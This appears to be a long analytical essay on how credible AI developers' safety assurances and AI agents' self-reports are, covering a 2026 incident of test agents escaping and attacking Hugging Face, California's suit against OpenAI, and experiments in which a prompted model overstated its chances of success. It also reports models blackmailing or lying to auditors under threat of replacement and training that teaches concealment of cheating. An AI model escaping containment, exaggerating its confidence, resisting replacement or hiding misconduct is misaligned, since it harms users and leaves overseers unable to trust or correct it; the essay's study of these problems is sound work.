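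Karnofsky's point follows from the credibility condition. A pledge to pause raises the gain from a false assurance, g, because the developer loses more by reporting honestly. Suppose a developer would lose 100 from a pause but, without the pledge, would lose only 10 from the bad publicity of honestly reporting the same capability. If q = 0.2 and the developer bears none of the harm, dropping the pledge reduces the penalty needed to keep the report honest from 500 to 50. Anthropic's risk reports may therefore be more believable now, although the company is free to carry on after reporting a danger.

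The episode shows that a pledge only weakly binds a company that can rewrite it. Anthropic announced the change openly, so there was nothing to detect. Such a pledge holds only as long as keeping it harms the company less than the criticism for withdrawing it would. As models become more valuable, a company loses more by pausing, so it is most likely to drop the pledge when the pledge would matter most. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

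Penalties for breaking promises can also lead companies to make vaguer ones. Shortly before California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher finds it much thinner than Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, because it defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The framework, which has legal force, therefore left most decisions to Anthropic, whose detailed promises were in the voluntary policy. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns on these issues, and calling the framework thin is partly a judgement.

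### Pauses, a shelved model and outside evaluators

Later in 2026, developers took some actions that required more sacrifice than making statements. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said in August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its higher-risk training for several weeks and stopped external cybersecurity evaluations. In late September, after another incident, OpenAI announced a wider pause for its most capable models and said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

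Reuters then reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI's annualised revenue was between $40 billion and $70 billion, according to press reports. Under the assumptions used in the earlier estimate for Anthropic, a three-month delay would cost OpenAI roughly $250 million to $440 million.

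A careless company might also have shelved the model, because customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and another attack would have brought more lawsuits. The cost of shelving it therefore doesn't by itself show that OpenAI was acting out of concern for the public. Suppose a regulator thinks a developer is as likely to be careful as careless, and that a careful one would certainly shelve such a model. If two-thirds of careless developers would also shelve it, the decision raises the regulator's estimate that the developer is careful from 50 per cent to only 60 per cent. If just one in nine would, the estimate rises to 90 per cent.

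The pauses are weaker evidence than the shelved release because they followed incidents that outsiders already knew about or would soon learn of. By then, OpenAI was under pressure from investigators, legislators and the press, and it needed time to repair its test environments. OpenAI found GPT-6.1 Astra's failure in its own tests and could more easily have played it down. But it shelved the model during the same scandal, and a developer that shelves one model can release an improved one soon afterwards. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a release was delayed for safety or for ordinary product reasons.

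Outside evaluators could be more useful in the long run because they make later statements easier to check. In September, Anthropic committed to embedding third-party evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Hosting evaluators is an installment cost, which a company pays over time and can stop paying. In Quek's experiments, installment costs were the only kind of signal that was not significantly more convincing at a high cost than at no cost. Doubt is reasonable here because a developer could end the arrangement just before an unwelcome finding, or restrict what the evaluators see or publish.

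The commitment will mean more if the evaluators can report directly to a regulator and the developer can't choose or dismiss them. The evaluators would also need methods different from the developer's own, or they may miss the same dangers the developer missed. A developer that accepted those terms would give up much of its control over whether bad findings are disclosed, which a company with something to hide would be reluctant to do.

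### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Altman said was the first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's published rules for managing dangerous capabilities. The Midas Project alleged that this rating required special safeguards against the model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it could do, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. The group argued that OpenAI had therefore violated SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

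OpenAI disputed this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI argued that the rule didn't apply to GPT-5.3-Codex because the model lacked that autonomy. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report that accompanied the model.

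The dispute was over what the rule meant and what the model could do. Several critics thought the rule was clear. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said OpenAI seemed to be calling its criteria ambiguous rather than admitting that it hadn't followed or updated its plan. The Midas Project said OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. When a company clarifies a rule only as it releases the product, outsiders have no chance to object beforehand, and the company already knows which reading suits it.

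OpenAI assessed GPT-5.3-Codex's abilities through indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't rule out this ability, because an earlier, less advanced model already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. That model's results are a reason for doubt, but they don't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had crossed a threshold that nobody could measure exactly.

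The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. The allegation that OpenAI broke the law remains unproven.

Whoever is right, the dispute shows how vague wording lowers q. To penalise a developer, the state must prove what the developer did and that this broke the rule. If courts accepted the developer's reading of an ambiguous rule half the time, q would halve and the necessary penalty would double. Ambiguity also makes it easier to argue that a misleading statement about compliance was reasonable and made in good faith, which is a defence under SB 53.

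A regulator could remove much of this advantage by reading ambiguous rules against the company that wrote them, as courts often do with insurance contracts. OpenAI would then have had to apply the stricter reading or change the rule before the release. This follows the same logic as treating a safety score of "between 0.3 and 0.6" as a claim of 0.3. Developers might respond by removing the rule altogether, so the approach works best if the law also sets a minimum for what a framework must contain.

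Google's framework is similarly unclear about when an update requires new evaluations. The company promises them when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026, it released a version of Gemini 3's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, Google first said that its evaluations of the older model still applied, and later said that additional evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think release, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but doesn't report that Google confirmed this.

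Precise rules are easier to check, though companies don't always follow them. In August 2025, xAI's framework said the company wouldn't deploy a model that lied more than half the time on the MASK test. One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent. Outsiders could spot the discrepancy immediately because the rule contained a number. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a coding model. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control may be greater in models that carry out tasks, which is a good objection if the limit was meant to guard against that risk. SB 53 wasn't yet in force, so xAI faced little more than criticism.

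Some experts still prefer flexible rules. The policy writer Dean Ball has said that SB 53's lack of detailed requirements is arguably a strength, because the technology is changing too quickly for legislators to define the best standards. Gallagher accepts that legislators shouldn't write technical standards, but would give the job to an independent body, as the United States does with accounting rules. Such a body could also settle what a rule means before a company releases a model, which nobody had the authority to do for GPT-5.3-Codex.

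### California's suit over OpenAI's assurances

The attack on Hugging Face led California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, to sue OpenAI in the San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026, a more direct legal test of a developer's assurances. A Reuters report in Hindustan Times, *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, describes the suit as the first by a state over the cyberattacks.

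According to California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments that they couldn't break out of. Bonta alleges that these assurances were misleading and that OpenAI didn't follow its own policies, continued its experiments despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak, and "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped.

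If OpenAI ignored those signs and kept promising constant oversight, it knowingly deceived the public. But if it missed them, its assurances may have been sincere but careless, and a penalty for deliberate lying wouldn't have deterred them. Bonta doesn't have to prove which happened to win on deception, because California's unfair competition law doesn't require proof of intent.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* sets out the two legal claims:

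- **Unfair competition.** The state says that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing, and that it allowed its agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission.
- **Public nuisance.** The state says that unsafe testing harms the community, and that the potential harm outweighs any social value the testing has.

Only part of the state's case concerns OpenAI's honesty. A company can create a nuisance without saying anything false, so if the state won only on the nuisance claim, that would show that the testing was dangerous but not that the assurances were misleading.

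Bonta doesn't list SB 53 among the statutes on the front of the complaint, and IBTimes UK lists only the two claims above. The unfair competition law covers "unlawful" practices as well as deceptive ones, so the state could support its first claim by arguing that OpenAI violated SB 53. Reports of the suit from Reuters, the Associated Press and Agence France-Presse don't mention such an argument. The unfair competition law has some advantages for the state over SB 53, because it has no exception for statements made reasonably and in good faith and doesn't require the state to show that a statement concerned catastrophic risk.

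Bonta is asking for court orders to make OpenAI stop the alleged violations and test its models safely. He also wants OpenAI to return money it acquired through unfair competition, give up profits from the alleged misconduct and pay penalties of up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant. The total penalty will depend mainly on what the court counts as a violation. If it found 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI organisations named in the suit, the penalty would be at most $400,000. It could be far larger if the court counted every customer who received a misleading assurance. Giving up profits could also cost OpenAI far more than $400,000, but the state would have to show how much OpenAI gained from its testing practices or its statements about them.

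OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded that the state seemed to be singling out his company for a problem that all the major AI laboratories had found (Khaleej Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026). He told the Associated Press, in a report carried by KSL, that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions. He also said that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to.

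The point about other laboratories has some merit. Four days before Bonta sued, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. Their filing, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), cites incidents involving Anthropic's models as well as OpenAI's. But if all developers struggle to contain their agents, one developer's assurance that it has contained its agents is more likely to be false. OpenAI's stronger defence may be that it had warned about the dangers of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, so nobody who had read those warnings would take its assurances as a guarantee. Bonta cites the same warnings as evidence that OpenAI knew the risks.

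The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has disclosed. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though this is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta alleges that OpenAI then refused to describe all of the incidents in detail and answered his subpoenas mostly with public information, company blog posts and redacted messages. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* dates an investigative subpoena to September, while IBTimes UK dates it to October.

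Assurances about internal testing are especially hard to check because outsiders don't see the tests or most of the failures. OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it about the attack. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI and other developers have often disclosed such incidents weeks or months later, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. The chance of detecting a false claim about internal testing may therefore be well below the one in five used in the running example, unless a model harms someone who reports it.

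When Bonta announced the suit, he called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", using a count that OpenAI had given his office. This could discourage other developers from being equally frank. A developer that expects every admission to appear in a lawsuit has a reason to keep fewer records or define incidents narrowly. In September, OpenAI had promised to err on the side of transparency when it wasn't sure whether an incident was significant. A court or legislature could protect that kind of disclosure by reducing penalties for incidents that a developer reports promptly and keeping the full penalty for those it conceals.

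The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on 22 November. The suit was still at an early stage, and no court had ruled on whether OpenAI had misled anyone or created a nuisance.

### Whether customers punished anyone

Customers could have reacted much faster than a court, but reported revenue shows no sign that they left in large numbers. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests, but its revenue grew by 47 per cent between the second and third quarters, to about $17 billion. Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion at the end of September, compared with reports of more than $40 billion in mid-August. The OpenAI figures are uncertain, and such a large rise in seven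 weeks may mean that the two reports measured different things.

Rapid growth can hide a substantial penalty. If Anthropic's revenue would have grown by 60 per cent without the bad news, the news cost it about $1.5 billion in revenue in one quarter, despite record sales. Nobody knows how fast it would have grown. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, but its models also compared poorly with OpenAI's for part of that time, which could explain the slowdown just as well. If a developer has more demand than computing power, new customers can also take up the capacity that others leave, so its revenue barely changes.

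Customers may also have had little reason to leave. The known victims were mostly other organisations, such as Hugging Face and government agencies, so a business that used ChatGPT to write software might have suffered no harm. A customer that wanted to punish OpenAI would have found similar problems at the company's main rival. Some buyers may even have taken the attack as evidence of how capable the models were.

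Total revenue is therefore a poor test of whether the reputational penalty works. A better test would compare renewal rates between customers for whom a security failure is especially damaging, such as banks and hospitals, and customers with less to lose. If the customers with more to lose left OpenAI at an unusually high rate after July and the others didn't, the incident would be a more likely explanation than a change in prices or in the quality of rival models. To learn whether those customers were punishing OpenAI for the attack or for the assurances that preceded it, researchers would also need an incident at a developer that had made no such assurances.

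## AI agents that report how likely they are to succeed

Many AI agents state how confident they are before they start a task, and the user decides whether to hand it over. If the agent gains from getting the work, it has a reason to overstate its chances. A programmer who gives an agent one task after another can punish false claims by no longer using it. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) found that, in their model, the risk of losing the user's trust is not enough to keep such reports honest.

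### The game

In each of two rounds, a user can do a task herself or pay an AI agent to try it. In the version Arghal and colleagues use in their experiments, a finished task is worth 1 to her. If she does it herself, she always succeeds but spends effort worth 0.50, which leaves her 0.50. The agent charges 0.10, which it keeps even if it fails. It has an 85 per cent chance of completing an easy task and a 15 per cent chance of completing a hard one, so delegating leaves her 0.75 on average for an easy task and 0.05 for a hard one. She should therefore delegate the easy tasks and do the hard ones herself, but only the agent knows which tasks are easy.

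The agent learns its chance of success and reports it as high or low. The user then decides whether to delegate the task. She sees whether the agent succeeds only if she delegates, because otherwise the agent never attempts the task.

The user is unsure about both the agent's honesty and its ability. An honest agent always reports the truth, while a strategic one says whatever earns it the most in fees. An able agent finds 80 per cent of tasks easy, and a less able one 20 per cent.

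A single report can raise her opinion of the agent's honesty and lower her opinion of its ability. Suppose she initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the agent is honest and a 50 per cent chance that it is able, and she expects strategic agents always to claim high confidence. If the agent reports low confidence, she concludes that it is honest. But she also learns that it found the task hard, so she lowers her estimate of the chance that it is able to 20 per cent.

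### Why honest reporting unravels

In the credibility condition, the gain from a false claim, g, is this round's fee. The penalty, F, is the next round's fee, which the agent loses if the user stops trusting it. The agent bears none of the user's loss, so a is zero. A false claim about a hard task ends in failure 85 per cent of the time. If every failure cost the agent its next fee, it would tell the truth as long as it valued that fee at least 1.18 times (1/0.85) as much as the current one.

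However, the threat of losing its next fee deters the agent from lying only if the user suspects that it might lie. Suppose she believes that even strategic agents report honestly. She then takes a high report to mean that the task was easy, and since 15 per cent of easy tasks fail anyway, she attributes a failure to bad luck. The agent can therefore give a high report on a hard task, collect the fee and keep its reputation even if it fails. An honest low report would hurt its reputation more, because she would think it less able.

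Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium in either round. In the last round the agent has no future fee to lose, so it overstates its chances whenever a high report would get it hired. The proof for the first round assumes that the user does not refuse all work in the last round when both sides would gain from delegation. Without that assumption, an honest outcome is possible, but only if the agent would earn the same by lying.

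The user could restore the penalty by committing in advance to drop any agent whose high-confidence claim fails, whatever she thinks caused the failure. A sufficiently patient agent would then be honest in the first round. But she would also have a 15 per cent chance of losing an honest agent each time she delegated an easy task.

A longer relationship would give the user better evidence about the agent. When an honest agent claims high confidence, it succeeds about 85 times in 100, while an able agent that always claims high confidence succeeds only 71 times. One failure isn't enough to tell these agents apart, but 100 outcomes usually would be. Arghal and colleagues use the last round to represent the rest of a longer relationship and don't solve the longer game. They also assume that the user never delegates a task just to learn about the agent.

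### When the agent exaggerates and when it undersells itself

How often a strategic agent bluffs depends on how much trust it has to spare. The table covers a user who delegates only after a high report and would do so even if every strategic agent always claimed high confidence. The middle column shows how one delegated task would change her trust in that case.

| Agent's reputation | Effect of one delegated task | How often the agent bluffs on hard tasks |
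|---|---|---|
| Robust | She trusts the agent even if it fails | Always |
| Fragile | She trusts it after a success but not after a failure | Always if this fee matters more than 0.85 times as much as the next, otherwise sometimes |
| Exposed | She distrusts it whatever happens | Always if this fee matters more than the next, otherwise sometimes |

For example, if the user thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the agent is honest and a 90 per cent chance that it is able, its reputation is robust and a strategic agent always bluffs. If she thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that it is honest and a 50 per cent chance that it is able, its reputation is fragile. By the paper's formulas, a strategic agent that cares three times as much about the next fee as about this one then bluffs on 33 per cent of hard tasks, and the user gives it another chance after about 61 per cent of failures. If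 it bluffed less often, she would give it another chance after every failure, which would give it reason to bluff more.

In the model of hidden quality Wolitzky describes, a good reputation restrains a firm by giving it more to lose. An AI agent with a very good reputation also has more to lose, but it loses nothing from a single failure.

Strategic agents may also report low confidence on easy tasks, but only if the user takes a low report as at least as good a sign as a high one. Honest agents make this difficult because they always report easy tasks as easy. Arghal and colleagues show that, for the user to read reports this way, she must think the agent is more likely to be strategic than honest. Strategic agents that call easy tasks hard must also call some hard tasks easy. If the user thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the agent is honest, for example, a strategic agent would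 have to call every easy task hard and at least two thirds of hard tasks easy.

### A language model in the agent's place

Arghal and colleagues then had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, play the agent. In the prompt, they explained the game, told the model it was able and strategic, and asked it to maximise its fees. They also gave it its exact chance of success, so a false report could not be an honest mistake. They combined 25 starting opinions about the agent with four levels of importance for the first round, which made 100 situations. They asked for 20 reports on an easy task and 20 on a hard one in each situation, and 3,999 of the 4,000 answers were usable.

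The model claimed high confidence on 98 per cent of the easy tasks and on 56 per cent of the tasks that the prompt said it would probably fail. In 16 of the situations, a perfectly strategic agent would always have bluffed, because the user would have trusted a high report and the current fee mattered more than the next one. In those situations, the model bluffed 72 per cent of the time.

The model seems to have held back because it misjudged the user, not because it was reluctant to lie. It also had to state how much it expected to earn from each report. When those amounts differed, it chose the report with the higher expected earnings 95 per cent of the time. But when the user was certain to accept a high report, the model put the chance of acceptance at only 68 per cent on average. It also expected less than half of the next fee when no failure could have cost it that fee.

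The experiment shows what one model does when a prompt tells it to be strategic. It can't show whether a model would exaggerate in a commercial product without that instruction. The rate of bluffing ranged from 56 to 86 per cent across five wordings of the prompt, and the headline figure comes from the wording with the lowest rate. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that the model exaggerates than of how often it does so. The model so rarely undersold itself that the experiment could not test the theory of when agents do this.

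In a further experiment, the model answered multiple-choice mathematics questions and estimated its chance of success, which it could report as any probability from 0 to 1. The researchers asked each question both plainly and as part of the game, and collected 1,088 pairs of answers to 478 questions.

| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
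| Correct answers | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Extra confidence when right rather than wrong | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
| Correct answers when confidence was 90% or more | 86.8% | 74.0% |

Overconfidence doubled from 9.6 to 19.2 points, but almost two thirds of the increase came from worse answers rather than higher reported chances of success. Arghal and colleagues could not establish why the answers got worse. The third row shows a clearer problem with the reports, which became less useful for telling good answers from bad ones. The model also made little use of the finer scale, and 56 per cent of its reports in the game were exactly 1. The theory covers only two possible reports, so it doesn't predict how far a strategic agent would exaggerate on a continuous scale.

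### What the exaggeration costs the user

Arghal and colleagues calculate that the model's bluffing would destroy 68 per cent of the gains from delegation for a user who took every report literally. Lost information accounts for 71 per cent of that loss. Even a user who knew exactly how often the agent bluffed couldn't recover that share, because she couldn't tell which high reports were false. She could avoid the other 29 per cent by ignoring high reports from agents that weren't worth the risk, if she judged their honesty and ability correctly.

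The loss depends heavily on ability. Delegating an easy task leaves the user 0.25 better off on average than doing it herself, and delegating a hard one leaves her 0.45 worse off. The table applies these amounts to 100 tasks, assuming the user believes every report.

| Agent's behaviour | Gain with an able agent | Gain with a less able agent |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 20 | 5 |
| Bluffs at the measured rate | 14.6 | −15.2 |
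| Always bluffs on hard tasks | 11 | −31 |

If every agent is strategic, delegation benefits this user only if more than 64 per cent of agents are able. Even if all are able, she gains 36 per cent less than she would from honest agents. These figures assume that the agent bluffs at the measured rate in the first round and always bluffs in the second, where the researchers didn't measure bluffing. If it bluffed at the measured rate in both rounds, the threshold would fall to about 51 per cent.

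The same assumption affects the 68 per cent figure, because about two thirds of that loss falls in the second round. Arghal and colleagues also apply the able agent's rate of bluffing to less able agents. In a smaller test, the model bluffed about 11 percentage points less often when told in the prompt that it was less able, so the calculation probably overstates the harm.

More suspicion doesn't always help. A user who knows the rate of bluffing but underestimates the agents' ability turns down too much good work. When more than 73 per cent of agents are able, she does worse than a user who believes every report.

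Checking the work may be more useful. Arghal and colleagues describe a pilot study by Doula and colleagues (2026) in which 180 people could accept an AI assistant's recommendation or pay to verify it. Giving users feedback after each item and scoring their own decisions roughly halved how often they accepted wrong recommendations without verifying them. But the assistant's way of reporting was fixed, so the study doesn't show how a strategic agent would respond to a more careful user.

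### Paying for accurate forecasts

The user could make part of the agent's payment depend on the accuracy of its forecasts, instead of relying on lost trust. A scoring rule sets a reward or penalty based on the stated probability and the outcome. Under the Brier score, the penalty is the square of the difference between the two, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. An agent that states a 70 per cent chance of success gets a penalty of 0.09 if it succeeds and 0.49 if it fails.

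Suppose the agent believes it has a 40 per cent chance. If it says so, it pays 0.36 after a success and 0.16 after a failure, or 0.24 on average. If it claims 70 per cent, it pays 0.33 on average. In general, if the true chance is p and the agent reports x, the expected penalty is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p)

The agent can't change the last term, so it does best by reporting x = p, which makes the first term zero. A scoring rule is strictly proper if the truth is always the single best report. Such a rule avoids the difficulty with Sobel's weather forecaster, because nobody has to prove what the agent believed.

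### When the forecaster wants the job

The guarantee fails if the agent also gains from the decision. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) studies a principal who approves or refuses an agent's proposed action based on the agent's forecast. In the paper's example, the principal wants to approve any action with at least a 40 per cent chance of success, and approval is worth 0.09 to the agent. If the principal approved every report of 40 per cent or more, an agent with a 20 per cent chance would claim 40, because it would lose 0.2², or 0.04, by exaggerating and gain 0.09 from approval. The same claim would benefit any agent whose chance was between 10 and 40 per cent.

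The principal can solve the problem by raising the reported chance it requires for approval to 70 per cent. An agent with exactly a 40 per cent chance would face a penalty of 0.3², or 0.09, for claiming 70, which equals the value of approval. For agents with a lower chance, the penalty would exceed that value, so they don't exaggerate that far. Those between 40 and 70 per cent all claim 70 and get approval. As with Kartik's inflated language, many reports are false, but the principal can still make the right decisions.

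With the Brier score, the principal should set the bar at the break-even chance plus the square root of the value of approval. In the example, if approval is worth more than 0.36, this would put the bar above 100 per cent, so the principal would have to attach larger stakes to the score. The principal also needs to know how much the agent values approval. If approval were worth 0.16 instead of 0.09, agents with as little as a 30 per cent chance of success would claim 70 per cent.

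Another remedy is to cancel the agent's gain from the decision. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, designed scoring rules that keep experts truthful when they have a stake in the decision. In the example, subtracting 0.09 from the agent's payoff when it is approved would make truthful reporting its best choice again. Lovén and Tarkoma find that this leads to no better approval decisions than a correctly set bar, though honest numbers are more useful to anyone else who relies on them. A user in the Confidence Game could pay the agent the same amount whether or not she delegated, much as the central fund in Gujarat paid auditors a flat fee.

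Scoring an agent's forecast also requires an outcome, and there is none if the user keeps the task instead of giving it to the agent. Decision markets, which use forecasts of each option's results to choose between options, have the same problem. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that a fixed rule, such as always choosing the option with the best forecast, can give forecasters a reason to lie whatever scoring rule the market uses. Choosing partly at random can restore honesty, because every option then has some chance of being chosen and its forecast tested.

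*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out the drawback that the principal must sometimes choose an option that looks worse. In the Confidence Game, a user who delegated one in ten of the tasks that an honest agent called hard would lose 0.045 per hard task on average. The paper proposes instead to score forecasts of something related that the principal can observe whichever option it chooses.

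### Penalties for miscalibration

A user can also judge an agent by its record. If the agent reports a 60 per cent chance of success on many tasks, it should succeed on about 60 per cent of them. Forecasts that match results in this way are calibrated. Guo and Shmaya (2021), in *Costly miscalibration*, model a platform that gives a customer forecasts and incurs a penalty when they are miscalibrated. An earlier version, *Costly Miscalibration in Communication* (2018), defines miscalibration as a difference between the probabilities stated in a message and the true probabilities given that message.

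When the penalty for miscalibration is low, the platform's forecasts are further from the truth and the customer responds less to them. With a high penalty, the platform can do as well as if it could commit in advance to a reporting rule. Guo and Shmaya therefore treat the size of the penalty as a measure of the platform's power to commit.

Commitment doesn't guarantee full honesty, as Ederer and Min's testing company showed. Suppose an agent faces 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones in the Confidence Game, where delegating a task is worthwhile if its chance of success is at least 60 per cent. The agent could say "60 per cent" about all the easy tasks and 28 of the hard ones, and "15 per cent" about the other 22. About 60 per cent of the first 78 tasks would succeed, so a calibration test would find almost nothing wrong. The user would delegate those 78 tasks instead of only the 50 easy ones,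 yet gain nothing compared with doing all 100 herself.

*Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) likewise finds that coarse forecasts can pass a calibration test while telling the listener less than truthful forecasts would. A Brier score discourages this better because it rewards an agent for separating easy tasks from hard ones. In the example, coarse forecasts would raise the average penalty by more than two thirds. To deter them, the stakes attached to the score would still have to outweigh the fees from the 28 extra tasks.

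Small exaggerations are also hard to detect from an agent's track record. Lovén and Tarkoma show that halving the exaggeration roughly quadruples the number of outcomes needed to detect it. A user with a few dozen results can catch an agent whose claims are wildly wrong, but not one that overstates its chances by a few percentage points each time.

### Exaggeration that comes from training

An agent may exaggerate its chance of success, even if it isn't told to be strategic, when its training rewards it for working without supervision. In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) study agents whose reward depends on both calibration and autonomy, meaning permission to act without human approval. They prove that if some tasks are beyond the agent's reliable ability and the principal enforces a meaningful safety standard, the agent can maximize any two of helpfulness,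 calibration and autonomy, but not all three. For example, it can choose the best actions and report its confidence honestly if it accepts that the principal will sometimes refuse permission.

With a Brier score, an agent exaggerates its confidence by half the ratio of the weight on autonomy to the weight on calibration, if the chance of approval rises one for one with stated confidence. If autonomy has a fifth of the weight of calibration, the agent's reports are 10 percentage points too high. Lovén and colleagues prove that, for one broad class of agents, a standard training method moves reports away from calibration whenever the reward gives any weight to autonomy.

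The researchers tested their predictions in 540 configurations using best-of-N selection, which generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. The results confirmed all five predictions, and the researchers repeated the test on two more families of open-weight models. The effects were large, at 1.1 to 5.35 standard deviations, though they warn that their method inflates the largest ones. Best-of-N selection doesn't change the model, so the experiment is better evidence of which reports earn the highest reward than of what a model would learn from months of training.

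Lovén and colleagues identify separating roles as one remedy. For example, a developer could have one model do the work and another estimate its chance of success, and reward the second only for accuracy. Exaggerating would then not increase the second model's reward. But the second model might have less information than the first about how hard the task is, and if the two had similar training, it might be overconfident about the same tasks as the first.

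## AI systems that report their own misconduct or inner states

When an AI agent overstates its chance of success, the outcome of the task gives the user some evidence of the overstatement. Developers also want to ask agents whether they cheated, whether they are pursuing a hidden goal and, in some cases, whether they have feelings, but those answers are harder to check. It is also unclear what would count as a penalty for a false answer, since an AI system has no money to pay a fine.

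### What a penalty is for an AI system

The most direct penalty is a lower score during training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The penalty works even if the model doesn't anticipate the score or care about it. If false reports score worse on average than honest ones, training will make them less frequent. The credibility condition then describes which reports training reinforces, rather than which reports a calculating expert would choose.

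Training can penalize a model for lying by lowering its score, but a user who catches the finished model in a lie can't. The model may still keep the habits it learned in training, even where nobody checks, whereas a company that told the truth only for fear of fines would have no reason to continue once the fines stopped. The user therefore depends on honesty learned in training carrying over to new situations, which is less likely if the model can tell a test from real use.

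Losing work is a penalty only for an agent that acts as if it wants work. In the Confidence Game, the model was prompted to maximise its fees. Most models earn nothing from their users, so the developer bears the loss when users leave. That gives the developer a reason to retrain the model, but the model's reports won't change until the developer does so.

A developer could also threaten to withdraw a model that lies. This threat gives the model no reason to be honest if the developer plans to replace it in a few months anyway. If a model does act to stay in use, the threat may make it less honest, since admitting misconduct could get it withdrawn. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) cites experiments in which models under pressure, including the threat of replacement, used blackmail, leaked company information or lied to auditors.

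Withdrawing models that admit misconduct can increase the share that conceal it, even if no model anticipates being withdrawn. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model. Two behave well, four misbehave and admit it, and four misbehave and deny it. If the developer discards the four that admit misconduct, four of the remaining six are concealing it, compared with four of the original ten.

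*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021), an early proposal for enforcing standards on AI statements, argued that society can't hold an AI system to account as it does an employee, so rules must settle which people or companies answer for what the system says. It called for a standard against "negligent falsehoods", statements that AI systems of the time should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. Certifiers would assess whether systems were reliably truthful, and adjudicators would rule on disputed statements.

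Under this standard, a statement must be true, whether or not the system believes it. This would close a loophole, because training that rewarded a useful falsehood but penalised insincerity could produce a system that believes the falsehood. Evans and colleagues call this strategic delusion. They also warn that political interests could capture the bodies that decide what is true and use them for censorship or propaganda.

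### Why punishing misconduct alone teaches concealment

Suppose a grader deducts 500 points whenever it learns that a model has cheated, but discovers only one hidden case in five. A model that admits cheating loses 500 points for certain, while one that keeps quiet loses 100 on average. Training will discourage cheating that gains less than 100 points, but the model will learn to hide any cheating it still does. This problem remains even if the grader discovers nine hidden cases in ten, because a model that keeps quiet then loses 450 points on average, still less than 500.

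*Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) found in experiments that training a model against a lie detector, which estimates whether the model's statements are false, could produce either honesty or evasion. The training reduced deception when the detector caught a high proportion of lies, when the model learned from answers collected in advance, and when the training strongly discouraged departures from the model's original behaviour. The last two conditions probably help because they make the model less likely to come across an evasive answer that scores well.

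Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how lenient an authority must be if it wants people to report themselves. In their model, someone who has broken a rule can report it and pay a fixed sanction, r, or stay silent and risk a larger one. A person who is indifferent to risk reports if

r ≤ qF

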